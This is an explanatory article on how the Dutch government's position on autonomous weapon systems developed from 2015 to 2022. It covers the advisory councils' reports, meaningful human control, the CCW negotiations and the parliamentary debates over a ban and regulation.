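# The Dutch cabinet's 2022 response on autonomous weapons and its turn toward binding international rules

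## Dutch policy on autonomous weapons from 2015 to the 2021 advice

On 17 June 2022 the Dutch ministers of Foreign Affairs and Defence told parliament that the Netherlands would work for an explicit international ban on fully autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without human involvement. For partially autonomous weapons, which have autonomous functions but can remain under human control, they wanted more specific international rules, for example in a new treaty protocol. Earlier cabinets had also rejected fully autonomous weapons but considered existing law sufficient.

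The ministers were answering a report by two advisory bodies. The Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) independently advises the Dutch government and parliament on foreign policy and defence, and the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law (CAVV) covers legal questions. The cabinet had based its policy on their earlier joint report on autonomous weapons, from 2015.

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons. A protocol binds the states that join it, but CCW members decide by consensus, so a single government can hold up a new one. Experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has held the talks since 2017.

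### Meaningful human control

Much of the Dutch debate concerns the phrase "meaningful human control". The idea is based on three duties under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Attackers must distinguish combatants and military targets from civilians (distinction). They may not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain (proportionality), and they must take practical steps to limit civilian harm (precaution).

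Each duty requires a judgment about a particular place and moment. In 2015 the councils wrote that fully autonomous weapons cannot make such judgments independently, and they repeated this in their second report, published in English as the AIV and CAVV's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022). A person must therefore understand enough about the weapon and its surroundings, and have enough influence over its use, to make the judgment instead. The phrase does not specify whether that person must exercise control when the weapon selects a target and fires or at some earlier point, such as the decision to launch. From 2016, the Dutch cabinet held that control at the earlier point could be enough.

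### The 2015 advice

In April 2015 the ministers of Foreign Affairs and Defence put five questions to the AIV and CAVV, including whether existing law could cope with autonomous weapons and whether the councils supported a moratorium on developing fully autonomous ones. Christof Heyns, the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had called for such a moratorium in 2013. The councils replied that October in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2015), which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person has decided to deploy it, selects and attacks targets fitting predefined criteria without human intervention, and that nobody can stop once the attack has begun.

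Publications on autonomous weapons usually classify weapons by the human's place in the "loop" of selecting and attacking targets. With a person in the loop, the human picks the target and the weapon strikes it. With a person on the loop, the weapon picks its own targets but an operator can step in, as with the Goalkeeper gun on Dutch frigates and the Patriot air-defence missile. With everyone out of the loop, nobody can stop the attack after activation. The councils' example was the Israeli Harpy, an unmanned aircraft that flies a search pattern over a set area and attacks enemy radar installations. Its operators do not know in advance which radars it will attack.

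The AIV and CAVV thought that this picture left out most of what people do. Before a Harpy takes off, someone has set the objective, chosen the type of target and the weapon, limited the area and the time, considered the civilians nearby and decided to launch. The councils called this the "wider loop". In their view, a weapon such as the Harpy does not really decide anything, because it carries out rules that people wrote, and people still make the decision to use force, only earlier. A weapon would be "beyond the wider loop" only if people had no part in the targeting process.

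The councils also advised against a moratorium, which they considered neither expedient nor feasible at the time. The cabinet adopted their arguments and explained its reasoning in answers to the lower house of parliament on 30 May 2016, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2016). It argued that export controls were hard to apply because much of the technology was software with civilian uses, including in cars, aviation, health care and finance. Restrictions looked ineffective and would hurt those industries. The cabinet added that a debate that started from restrictions would get in the way of the talks on human control.

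The green party GroenLinks objected that feasibility should not settle whether a moratorium was desirable, and that chemical weapons also relied on technology with civilian uses. The cabinet replied that chemical weapons were decades old, fairly simple and tied to a few industries, while lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist. This explains why a ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to enforce, but it does not answer the objection about desirability. The cabinet also had to correct its March statement that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was not calling for a moratorium partly because one was unfeasible. The Dutch Red Cross had pointed out that the ICRC had taken no position on feasibility.

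### The cabinet's response of 2016 and its critics

The cabinet responded to the councils on 4 March 2016 and adopted their main conclusions. It rejected in advance the development and use of fully autonomous weapons, and accepted human control in the wider loop as sufficient. It also turned down a moratorium and promised to review the advice after five years. Its answers to the Tweede Kamer in May 2016 show what this meant in practice.

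The cabinet followed the councils in using NATO's targeting process, which has six phases. People first settle the mandate and the rules of engagement, choose the targets and the weapon, and plan the strike, including an estimate of collateral damage. They launch the weapon at the end of the fifth phase and assess its effects in the sixth. The cabinet wrote that selection and attack could in principle be autonomous if there was enough human control before and after. The Socialist Party asked whether control at the moment of selection and attack was crucial. The cabinet replied that it was not, because weapons that choose their own targets already existed and what mattered was careful deliberation beforehand and a commander who could answer for it afterwards. The liberal party D66 asked whether a person should still be able to intervene during deployment, and the cabinet again said no.

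This point troubled critics most. In April 2016 PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that had helped found the international Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, argued in its policy brief *Killer robots* that the cabinet had defined control so broadly that it meant nothing. After launch, a tank that was a lawful target may drive into a populated area, fleeing civilians may come close to it, or enemy soldiers may surrender, and nobody can call the weapon back. The ministers also had not said how wide the preset limits could be. PAX asked whether a weapon could search one street or a whole country, for an hour or a month, and whether it could target everyone in uniform or every man over sixteen.

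PAX wanted people to keep control over the actual selection and attack of targets, and it wanted a ban on weapons without such control. Its objection was only partly legal. PAX held that a human being should decide on life and death even if a machine could one day obey the law of war.

D66 asked the cabinet about the problem of changing circumstances. The cabinet answered that commanders must weigh it before launch and should not use the weapon if they expect changes that could affect the mission. It admitted that, with the technology of the day, very few situations would allow the weapon's use. This is a real restriction, but it covers only changes the commander can foresee, and PAX's examples are of things a commander may not foresee. The cabinet also declined to say exactly where meaningful human control ends, because every situation is different.

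Having accepted control in the wider loop, the cabinet considered new rules unnecessary as long as meaningful human control existed, because commanders and states remained answerable under existing law. It wanted a GGE with a mandate to discuss the issue, but not to negotiate restrictions such as a protocol. According to the cabinet, most of the 121 CCW members agreed, while twelve states and most campaign groups wanted additional restrictions. The cabinet hoped to prevent fully autonomous weapons from ever appearing, but it opposed talks aimed at the kind of instrument that its successor would propose in 2022.

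### The same position in 2021

Five years later, little had changed. In May 2021 Salima Belhaj, a D66 member of parliament, published a policy paper calling for a treaty that would guarantee meaningful human control over autonomous weapons and ban fully autonomous ones. She also wanted the government to specify which steps in the targeting process a human must carry out, and to keep public money out of fully autonomous weapons.

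The ministers replied on 28 June, in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Ministers van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2021). They acknowledged that their position still rested largely on the 2015 advice. They answered Belhaj's question about human tasks by referring to the 2016 response, which stated that people program the characteristics of the targets, decide on deployment and assess the effects. They counted the Netherlands, on the question of a treaty, among the states that thought existing law was sufficient for the time being but wanted more guidance on how to apply it. They were disappointed that states still could not agree on what meaningful human control was, and thought that disputes over the form of an agreement were delaying work on its substance. They said they would reassess their position once the AIV and CAVV had delivered new advice.

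The government received that advice on 8 December 2021. Two days later, Defence Minister Kamp repeated the old position in his answers to written questions from Boswijk, a Christian Democrat (Boswijk and Kamp, *Vragen van het lid Boswijk (CDA) aan de Minister van Defensie*, 2021). He wrote that nobody could use fully autonomous weapons in accordance with international law, so they were already "de facto" banned. Boswijk asked whether the Netherlands could at least argue for formal negotiations at the CCW's review conference, which was to open on 13 December. Kamp saw little point in calling for new instruments while states disagreed on the core concepts.

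Kamp defended this order in a debate on Belhaj's paper on the day the conference opened. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een notaoverleg* (2021), Van Ginneken of D66 objected that states could work out the definitions while negotiating a treaty. Kamp replied that eight years of talks had failed to produce agreed definitions, and that without them there would be no consensus and hence no treaty. He did not oppose a treaty in principle, and said it would be a good way to fill gaps in existing law if states found any.

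### The advice of December 2021

The cabinet had requested the new report on 30 June 2020, partly to have it before the review conference. It asked the councils nine questions, including ones on the state of the international talks, military strategy, options for arms control and the risk of terrorists using autonomous weapons. The councils dated their advice 3 December 2021, too late for the cabinet to form a new position before the conference.

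The AIV and CAVV described their approach as having two tracks, regulation and investment. (This differs from the "two-tier approach" common in the international talks, which would ban one class of autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.) In favour of regulation, they cited the rapid spread of partially autonomous weapons since 2015, possible abuse by states and armed groups, and private companies' growing role in setting standards. They also argued that the Dutch armed forces needed such weapons. For instance, a person reacts too slowly to stop an incoming hypersonic missile, while an air-defence system can respond in a split second. The councils accepted investment only in weapons under meaningful human control and subject to regulation.

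The 2021 advice called its plea for a ban on fully autonomous weapons the most important difference from 2015. It held that such weapons had already been unlawful in 2015 and still were, and that a new protocol would make the prohibition explicit. For partially autonomous weapons too, it mainly recommended making existing rules more specific. Kamp had used the same reading of the law to argue that a new instrument could wait. Belhaj, citing the advice, told him in the debate that the existing rules were too general and that writing the ban down would leave no room for misunderstanding.

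The councils still did not support a moratorium. They wrote that governments could hardly halt civilian research to prevent its military use, and that states did not agree on which weapons a moratorium should cover.

They also stopped describing human control with the terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "beyond the loop", which had not helped the international talks, and proposed to build it into every stage from design and procurement to deployment. The people who decide to use a weapon need at least a basic understanding of the information it processes and the setting in which it will operate. The councils also went further on accountability than in 2015. They suggested that states consider strict responsibility, under which a state answers for the damage its weapon causes, for example through a technical failure, even if it was not at fault.

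In place of the loops they adopted a scale of five levels from work by the scholars Noel Sharkey, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini:

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| I | A person selects the target and starts the attack |
| II | The weapon suggests targets and a person chooses among them |
| III | The weapon selects targets and a person must approve them |
| IV | The weapon selects and attacks, and a person can abort |
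| V | The weapon selects and attacks on the basis of goals that people set at planning or activation, with no further human involvement |

The councils treated level V as fully autonomous and therefore unlawful. This is hard to reconcile with their 2015 work, because a weapon that follows preset goals and cannot be recalled is close to what they then called an autonomous weapon, which could be acceptable with control in the wider loop. Yet they kept the 2015 definition and listed the Harpy among partially autonomous weapons. Kamp took a different view in the December debate, saying that a Harpy was under meaningful human control if a person had to approve the strike, and fully autonomous if not. The advice explicitly recommended a ban but left some doubt about which weapons it would cover.

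The ten recommendations to the government were, in brief:

1. Pay more attention to developments in autonomous weapons.
2. Actively pursue an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons, for which a CCW protocol is one route.
3. Take a more active part in drawing up international rules for partially autonomous weapons, and explore a protocol for these too.
4. Press other states to carry out legal reviews of new weapons, as Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires, or to write that duty into national law.
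5. Keep meaningful human control as the basis for regulation.
6. Develop and produce partially autonomous weapons jointly with partners in the EU and NATO, including the Americans and the British, and cooperate with them on export control and the screening of investments.
7. Encourage NATO allies to set common standards and make their systems work together.
8. Make explainable artificial intelligence, whose results users can understand, the basis of Dutch policy.
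9. Make agreements with companies and scientific institutions on development and procurement.
10. Ask for an update of the advice in good time.

Van Ginneken tried to turn the second and third of these into policy at once. In the December debate she tabled a motion asking the government to argue at the review conference for a protocol or separate treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. Kamp advised against it, and she had the motion held over when the Tweede Kamer voted. The house rejected a motion by Van Wijngaarden of the liberal-conservative VVD asking the cabinet to take no new position until it had responded to the advice and debated it with parliament.

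Kamp had promised a response within three months and predicted that it would refine the existing position. On 15 March 2022, ministers Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022) told the house in *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* that their departments needed more time to agree on a text and would send it in mid-April. They sent it on 17 June.

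## What the cabinet would ban and what it would regulate

In their letter of 17 June 2022, Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022) answered the councils' ten recommendations one at a time and called the result the new basis for Dutch policy on autonomous weapons. They agreed with nearly everything:

| No. | Subject | Did the cabinet agree? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More attention to developments | Yes |
| 2 | Ban on fully autonomous weapons | Yes, "in full" |
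| 3 | International rules for partially autonomous weapons | Yes |
| 4 | Legal reviews of new weapons | In part |
| 5 | Meaningful human control as the basis for rules | Yes, but without defining it |
| 6 | Joint development, export control and investment screening | Largely; some of it was already policy |
| 7 | Common standards in NATO | No explicit verdict, but a promise to press harder for them |
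| 8 | Explainable artificial intelligence | Yes |
| 9 | Agreements with companies and scientific institutions | Yes |
| 10 | Update of the advice | Yes, "at a future milestone" |

Recommendations 2, 3 and 5 together amount to a two-tier approach.

### The ban

The ministers wrote that the main purpose of a ban was to preserve human judgment in the deployment of autonomous weapons. They said the ban's definition would need very precise wording, because one that was too broad could outlaw weapons the Netherlands already depends on, such as the Goalkeeper gun and the Patriot missile.

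This was a realistic worry. Belhaj's 2021 policy paper, which the Tweede Kamer published, described autonomous weapons as ones that select and attack targets based on sensor input, with no further direct human input after deployment. Her example was the Goalkeeper. She considered it only partially autonomous and did not want to ban it, but a treaty that banned everything fitting her general description would have included it.

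The ministers also warned that a ban with too narrow a definition would have little practical effect. They gave no example, but one can be drawn from the 2021 advice. In some passages, the AIV and CAVV described fully autonomous weapons as systems that use machine learning to work out their own rules. They also borrowed a definition of partially autonomous weapons from the French defence ministry's ethics committee, under which such weapons cannot change their preprogrammed criteria or start using lethal force without a person. If a weapon had to rewrite its own criteria to count as fully autonomous, a ban would not cover any weapon that searches for targets by fixed criteria, no matter how large an area it searched or for how long.

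Ollongren came close to this narrow reading when she and Hoekstra discussed the letter with members of parliament on 5 October 2022. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022), she said that autonomous, "self-thinking" systems went much further than automatic ones such as the Goalkeeper. The Netherlands had no such systems, and she thought the technology did not yet exist in that form.

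The ministers' one reservation was that the armed forces, together with allies, had to be able to research fully autonomous weapons that potential adversaries might use or were already using, even if those weapons were incompatible with international law. The councils had recommended banning development as well as use, and the ministers did not say when research would count as development. Examining a captured weapon clearly would not, but building a copy to test a defence against it might.

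### Two descriptions of the banned weapons

The letter describes what the ban should cover in two ways. In the English text, under recommendation 2, ministers Hoekstra and Ollongren promised to support a ban on "fully autonomous weapon systems". In the Dutch original they wrote only "een verbod" ("a ban"), but the heading and their full acceptance of the recommendation make clear that they meant fully autonomous weapons. In the conclusion they wrote that states must explicitly prohibit weapons "that cannot be used in accordance with international law".

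These descriptions may not cover the same weapons. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to search an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes and attack any enemy warship it finds, and nobody can intervene after launch. The weapon is fully autonomous, which is level V on the councils' scale. But before launch, the commander knows the area, the type of target and that no civilians are present, and may be able to make every judgment the law requires. The cabinet argued in 2016 that this was possible in a few situations. A ban on full autonomy would cover this weapon, but a ban on weapons that nobody can use lawfully would not if the weapon has even one lawful use.

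Conversely, a partially autonomous weapon may be impossible to use lawfully. For example, a weapon could be partially autonomous because a person must approve each target it proposes, but its software could be so opaque that the person cannot tell why it chose those targets or what the attack will do. The AIV and CAVV noted that the ICRC wanted to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people could not sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

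One way to reconcile the descriptions is to define fully autonomous weapons as weapons that are not under meaningful human control, as Kamp did in December 2021 in Boswijk and Kamp's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2021). The two descriptions then largely coincide, because the opaque weapon is fully autonomous and the weapon at sea may not be. But full autonomy then depends on how people use the weapon rather than on the machine itself, so the same model could be fully autonomous in a city and not at sea. That makes it difficult to ban development, because states would have to classify a weapon before anyone had used it.

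In the October debate Hoekstra combined the two descriptions. He spoke of a ban on fully autonomous weapons that were also contrary to international law, and said he understood these to be systems without any human judgment. The extra condition narrows the ban only if some fully autonomous weapons have lawful uses, and the councils held that all of them are unlawful. When Hoekstra first described the ban this way, Belhaj asked whether he was changing the cabinet's position, and he said he was not.

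### The criteria for human control

For weapons outside the ban, the ministers said that the councils' criteria for human control were a good basis for regulation. The AIV and CAVV had drawn these mainly from work by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). There are five:

- Target: a high degree of autonomy may be acceptable if the weapon only stops incoming projectiles. It is harder to justify if the weapon uses lethal force against people, and no weapon may deliberately target civilians.
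- Duration: the longer a weapon operates, the more its surroundings can change, for instance because civilians enter the area. A high degree of autonomy is acceptable only for a limited time.
- Area: a larger area also makes the effects less predictable, so the area must be limited and the targets clearly defined.
- Circumstances: weapons should have less autonomy where there are many civilians. They may have more if states keep civilians out, or if the opponent is not there to disrupt the weapon or its communications.
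- Human-machine interaction: users must understand the consequences of deploying the weapon. Designers must make it switch off if it malfunctions or exceeds the planned time or area, and operators should be able to monitor it and intervene, especially when it may use lethal force.

These criteria address the questions PAX asked in 2016 about how large an area a weapon could search and for how long. But they contain no figures, so two governments could accept all five and still disagree about whether a particular weapon may search for an hour or a day.

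The ministers did not want to define meaningful human control. They wrote that the amount of control needed depends mainly on the operational context, which a single definition would not adequately reflect. Defending a ship against a missile on the open sea, for example, calls for different limits than chaotic fighting in a densely populated area. They also pointed out that states did not agree on the term itself, as some preferred "appropriate human control", "sufficient human control" or "human judgment".

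The ministers often wrote of preserving "human judgment", a phrase they took from the councils' explanation of meaningful human control. Humanitarian law places the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution on the people who plan, authorise or carry out an attack. Those people must judge, for example, whether a person or object has special protection. The ministers reasoned that human control is necessary because it preserves this judgment. The phrase was also useful in negotiations because CCW members had already agreed that human judgment must be preserved.

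Like "meaningful human control", the phrase leaves open when a person must exercise judgment. The councils had asked whether a person must explicitly approve each target or need only be able to block an attack, but they had not chosen between the two. Hoekstra told parliament that experts still disagreed about this and that he would rather stay away from individual cases. Without a definition of control, it is also hard to say where the ban ends and regulation begins, because the councils and Kamp had both used the absence of meaningful human control to identify the weapons that should be illegal.

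### The Goalkeeper and loitering munitions

The Goalkeeper gun illustrates the position in a fairly easy case. When a missile approaches a frigate on the open sea and the crew has set the gun to respond automatically, the gun detects the missile, selects it as a target and fires.

The ban would not apply to the Goalkeeper, because the ministers explicitly wanted to exclude it. Ollongren explained in October that people decide where to point the gun and whether it may respond automatically, and that they can stop it. On the councils' scale this is level IV. The crew may have little time to stop the gun, so much of the human judgment comes earlier, when the crew decides to switch it to automatic.

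The Goalkeeper also does well on the criteria for control. It targets projectiles rather than people, fires only briefly and at close range, and may have no civilians nearby on the open sea. In a busy harbour it would need tighter limits, although its technology and level on the scale would be the same.

Loitering munitions, such as the Harpy, are harder to classify. They can stay above an area until they find a particular target. Ollongren told parliament that the Advisory Committee on International Law and the Use of Conventional Weapons (AIRCW), which reviews new weapons for the defence ministry, had distinguished three types. The first attacks only after a person orders it to. The second selects and attacks targets according to preprogrammed parameters, but a person may still be able to stop it. The third works the same way, but a person cannot stop it. The committee had fewer legal and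 ethical objections to the first type than to the other two.

A munition that attacks only when an operator orders it to falls outside the ban under either description, if the operator understands enough to make a real decision. The criteria would then limit where and how long it may fly, and require that the operator can see the target's surroundings.

The munition that a person can still stop is at level IV, like the Goalkeeper. Its autonomy alone would not bring it under the ban, but it does worse than the Goalkeeper on the criteria. It may search a large area over land for a long time, people may be in or near its targets, and an enemy may jam the connection the operator needs to call off the attack. The AIRCW's greater objections to this type make sense even though a person nominally keeps a veto, and they suggest that a weapon's level of autonomy is a poor guide to how much regulation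 it needs.

The munition that nobody can stop fits level V, but the councils classed the Harpy as partially autonomous, which left the status of such weapons unclear. A munition with fixed parameters would not be fully autonomous under Ollongren's description of "self-thinking" systems either. If the test is whether anyone could use it lawfully, its status may depend on whether it searches for radars in an empty desert or for vehicles in a town. Ollongren said the cabinet would take the committee's advice into account but did not say whether the ban should cover this type. A ban that excluded it would have little effect on the weapons that armed forces are most likely to buy in the near future.

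### Weapons that target people

In May 2021, the ICRC proposed a simpler limit, that nobody should use autonomous weapons to target people, as part of a broader proposal for a treaty. Belhaj summarised the treaty proposal in written answers published by the Tweede Kamer, saying that the ICRC considered the existing law of war a good but insufficient foundation, and wanted to ban unacceptable autonomous weapons and regulate the use of others.

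The AIV and CAVV disagreed with the ICRC about human targets. They thought partially autonomous weapons under meaningful human control could lawfully attack combatants and people taking a direct part in hostilities, and that in some situations the risk to civilians would be minimal. They were stricter about use outside armed conflict, because human rights law allows lethal force only in exceptional cases. The ministers agreed that human rights law sets higher requirements there.

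Jasper van Dijk of the Socialist Party raised the ICRC proposal in the October debate and described its grounds as ethical. Hoekstra answered that the Netherlands should follow the law of war, which distinguishes between combatants and non-combatants and requires proportionality. Van Dijk also cited the defence ministry's own review committee, which had said that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers, or soldiers who are still fighting from those who are out of action. Ollongren replied that civilians have legal protection and that the ministry must test new weapons against international law and meaningful human control.

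Hoekstra was right that the law of war permits attacks on combatants, but this does not answer the ethical objection that a machine should not select any human being to be killed. It also does not address the committee's technical point. A soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded is no longer a lawful target, and a weapon that recognises soldiers by their uniform or rifle may not detect the change. The ICRC's rule would avoid this problem by banning autonomous attacks on people. The Dutch position instead requires a person to foresee the problem or be able to intervene.

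### Weapon reviews and state responsibility

The cabinet accepted only part of the recommendation on weapon reviews. In the Netherlands, the AIRCW carries out the reviews that Article 36 requires. The committee advises the defence minister, at the minister's request or on its own initiative, under its founding decree, the *Besluit houdende instelling van de Adviescommissie Internationaal Recht en Conventioneel Wapengebruik* (Staatscourant, 2014).

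The ministers would continue to urge other countries to set up similar procedures and share their results where possible. They opposed mandatory full publication because of state security and commercial confidentiality. They also wanted states to decide for themselves whether to write the duty into national law, to avoid unnecessary obstacles. At home, they promised to look into giving the AIRCW a statutory basis. They rejected the councils' suggestion that it coordinate consultations with companies and research institutes, because this would obscure its task as a legal reviewer.

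The Netherlands publishes its own reviews, except for confidential information. For example, the Werkgroep Internationaal Recht en Conventioneel Wapengebruik's *Advies ter zake gebruik van* (2022) concerns a kit that adds laser guidance to unguided 70 mm rockets, such as those fired from Apache helicopters. Publication would matter more under a ban on weapons that nobody can use lawfully. Each state would first judge its own weapons, and if it kept the review secret, other states would struggle to check whether it had applied the ban honestly.

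The cabinet also left open a suggestion by the AIV and CAVV that states bear strict responsibility for damage caused by autonomous weapons. The two councils had pointed out that this would require a new treaty, and that space law already contained an example. The ministers acknowledged that existing international law did not provide for such a rule, whereas they presented their other plans as making existing law more specific. They promised to explore the options for state responsibility and were already helping to fund a SIPRI study on the subject.

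### Investment with allies

The ministers considered partially autonomous weapons indispensable for defending the Netherlands and NATO territory. They planned to contribute to NATO research on artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons, make more use of the European Defence Fund, and continue developing technology with individual countries such as Germany, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. But they did not want to depend completely on any other country, even an ally, for certain technologies.

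The investment is compatible with the ban so long as it goes to weapons under meaningful human control. The European Defence Fund similarly does not finance lethal autonomous weapons that rule out meaningful human control over decisions to select and attack human targets. The ministers also wanted the models and data behind military artificial intelligence to be traceable and explainable, and required commercial software to meet the defence ministry's guidelines. Export controls are less closely tied to the two tiers. Dutch and European authorities assess weapons with autonomous functions by the same criteria as other military goods, and licensing requirements for listed civilian technology with military uses apply regardless of how autonomous the final weapon is.

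The Netherlands has a stake in how broadly the ban is defined, because a broad definition could affect weapons it is paying to develop. Belhaj warned in October that small changes could bring a partially autonomous weapon very close to full autonomy. She wanted designers to build in human control from the start, and Ollongren agreed that it should be the starting point during research and development, before the ministry buys a weapon.

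## How far the cabinet committed itself to binding law

Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), in *Letter of 17 June 2022 to the House of Representatives*, described their change of position partly by comparing the Netherlands with other countries. They divided the countries in the international talks into four rough groups and wrote that the Netherlands had "for a long time" belonged to the second, which wanted to clarify existing law but would not yet support a ban. A year earlier, in the reply to Belhaj that the Tweede Kamer published, their predecessors had counted only three groups:

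| Position | Reply of June 2021 | Letter of June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law is enough, without further measures | A small group, including Russia | Group 1 |
| Existing law needs clarification, but no ban for now | A large group, including the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Sweden | Group 2 |
| A ban, for example on fully autonomous weapons, and obligations for permissible ones | About thirty countries in favour of a ban, including Austria and Pakistan | Group 3 |
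| A ban on many autonomous weapons and far-reaching obligations for the rest | Not listed separately | Group 4 |

The ministers did not say which group the Netherlands had now joined, but their plans match group 3 almost exactly. On paper, this separated the country from the Americans and the British. The new list also made the move look less drastic. In 2021, supporting a ban would have put the Netherlands at one end of the debate, but the 2022 list included a more radical group.

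Dutch politicians disagreed about how unusual the old position had been. According to the Tweede Kamer's record of the December 2021 debate, Kamp said the supporters of a treaty were Central and South American and African countries, along with Pakistan, Austria, Ireland and Portugal. Belhaj answered that most countries wanted a treaty combining bans and regulation, including Germany, Spain, Belgium and Norway. In her view, the Netherlands was in a small minority that saw no need for one.

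### What changed in the Dutch position

Both before and after June 2022, the cabinet considered fully autonomous weapons unlawful, insisted on meaningful human control and preferred to negotiate in the CCW. Kamp had told parliament in December 2021 that the "ban" on fully autonomous weapons would stand, by which he meant the ban he saw in existing law.

The ministers dropped Kamp's requirement that states agree on definitions and find gaps in existing law before making a new treaty. They acknowledged that states still disagreed on the definitions and on the need for a ban, but promised to work for one anyway. They did not claim that anyone had found a gap in the law, but thought it was worth making the existing rules more specific even if there was none.

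The change was smaller for partially autonomous weapons. The cabinet had already wanted more guidance on how to interpret the law, and it now wanted more specific rules based on the councils' criteria for human control.

### How binding the wording is

In the English text, ministers Hoekstra and Ollongren promised to "contribute to international efforts in support of a ban". In the Dutch original, they used "zich inspannen voor" ("make an effort for"), which sounds a little more active. In both versions, they committed only to making an effort, which left them a good deal of flexibility. The Netherlands could hardly have promised a result in a forum that decides by consensus.

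The ministers mentioned a CCW protocol twice, each time as an example. They also noted that other participants had repeatedly suggested a political declaration or a code of conduct instead, and that the outcome of the talks was still unclear. The ministers did not reject these alternatives, neither of which would be legally binding. Their letter does not contain the phrase "legally binding instrument", which diplomats commonly use for a treaty or protocol.

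The cabinet seems to have wanted the ban to be binding law. It wrote that states must "explicitly" prohibit weapons that cannot be used lawfully, and a political declaration cannot impose a legal prohibition. The protocol was also the only instrument the cabinet itself proposed.

The ministers committed themselves less firmly on partially autonomous weapons. They accepted the councils' recommendation on rules for these weapons, but in the English text they promise only to contribute to international discussions on preserving human judgment. Elsewhere they said they would advocate further regulation "where possible and appropriate". Van Ginneken, Belhaj and colleagues (2021) had sought a much firmer commitment in *Motie van het lid Van Ginneken c.s*, which Van Ginneken held over in December 2021. They asked the government to make binding agreements on these weapons with as large a coalition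 of countries as possible.

### What a protocol could add to existing law

According to the English text, further regulation is "not so much" a matter of developing new legal rules as of specifying existing ones. The Dutch text is stricter, with just "niet" ("not"). In both versions the sentence is part of a summary of the councils' advice, but the ministers adopted the idea in their own conclusion.

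Even if fully autonomous weapons are already unlawful, a protocol could settle points that the existing general duties leave open, such as how long a weapon may search for targets and whether an operator must be able to stop it. Governments that now interpret the general rules differently would have agreed on one interpretation, and lawyers reviewing a new weapon would have a more precise text to apply. Ollongren pointed out in October 2022 that international agreements would also give the arms industry clear limits.

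Calling this a specification of existing law has a legal advantage. A government that demands an entirely new prohibition risks implying that the weapons are lawful until the prohibition takes effect. Under the Dutch position, the Netherlands can still argue that the weapons are unlawful even if the negotiations fail.

A state that did not join the protocol would still have to follow the general duties of humanitarian law, and the Netherlands could argue that these already rule out fully autonomous weapons, but it could not hold that state to the protocol's definitions or limits. The ban would change little for the Netherlands itself, since the cabinet already rejected such weapons and Ollongren said the armed forces had none. Most of the benefit would come from other countries accepting it, so the ministers wrote that the states developing autonomous weapons needed to join.

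### The CCW or a separate treaty

Governments had already gone outside the CCW to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They negotiated separate treaties, which did not need the consent of every military power. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

Hoekstra and Ollongren acknowledged that a growing number of states and campaign groups wanted to do the same for autonomous weapons. They gave two reasons for staying in the CCW. First, all the countries that matter for these weapons took part in it, and many of them, including major military powers, had little interest in a separate process. The ministers thought it very doubtful that a treaty could be effective without them. Second, they believed the CCW could still make progress. Its members had endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019 and had since agreed on the need to preserve human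 judgment.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a government that would refuse to join a separate treaty can also block a CCW protocol, or let it pass and decline to join. Negotiating in the CCW does allow the rules to be drafted together with the military powers, which may make them more willing to accept the result, but it also lets them weaken the text or block it. A separate treaty could be stricter and come sooner, and might put some pressure on countries outside it, but at first it would mainly bind governments that already agreed. The ministers did not say how long they would wait for the CCW or what they would do if it failed.

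### The debate of October 2022

This was the main dispute when the ministers defended the letter in parliament that October. Only four members attended. Belhaj of D66, Boswijk of the Christian Democratic CDA and Valstar of the VVD all belonged to governing parties but wanted quite different things. The fourth, Van Dijk of the Socialist Party, also spoke for the Labour Party.

Belhaj welcomed the new position but, according to the Tweede Kamer, said it was time to act, because the world had been waiting for the CCW for years and nothing was happening there. She wanted the Netherlands to start a parallel process with willing countries, as it had done successfully on other subjects, and asked Hoekstra to take the lead personally. Van Dijk wanted a treaty that would ban fully autonomous weapons and regulate partially autonomous ones, and suggested Belgium, Switzerland, Brazil and Mexico as partners.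 He was willing to try the CCW first, but since a country such as Russia could veto a protocol there, he asked whether the Netherlands should then act outside it.

Hoekstra replied that the UN and the CCW were "by far" the most effective route, because countries would eventually have to agree there. He thought a ban made sense only if nearly every country supported it and others could check and enforce compliance, and he did not think a ban among a small group would work. But he told the members who doubted the whole effort that its difficulty was no excuse for not trying.

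Belhaj objected that the CCW route had failed for years and said he was still looking for an effective one. Hoekstra agreed that it would not be easy, but suggested that the war in Ukraine might make governments more willing to talk. He admitted this was a hope, and offered no evidence that the CCW would do better than before. When Van Dijk asked what parliament could hold him to and by when, Hoekstra called it a "life-threatening" question. He promised to raise the subject in talks with other governments, but named no result or date.

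#### NATO

Boswijk could accept a treaty, but only if the Netherlands signed it together with NATO. He said the INF Treaty on medium-range missiles had collapsed because one party did not comply, and warned that if something similar happened with autonomous weapons, the countries that did comply could be dangerously exposed. He also thought that rules might be more lenient for air defence at fixed sites or on ships than for mobile weapons.

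Belhaj then tried to use NATO as an argument for moving faster. She said that if everyone present could accept action within the alliance, the Netherlands should lead there, organise a conference and win over one or two allies at a time.

Hoekstra called the distinction between NATO and the UN "almost theoretical", because many of the same countries were involved in both. He said the Netherlands worked most closely with France, Germany, Spain and Finland, and later added Norway, Sweden and Italy. Finland and Sweden were still waiting to join NATO. The list answered the worry that the Netherlands would be on its own, but it was not a promise to wait for the whole alliance. It did not include the United States, and Kamp had said in December 2021 that the Americans saw the matter differently from several allies, including the Netherlands. Requiring every ally's approval before supporting a ban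 would in effect have added a second consensus rule.

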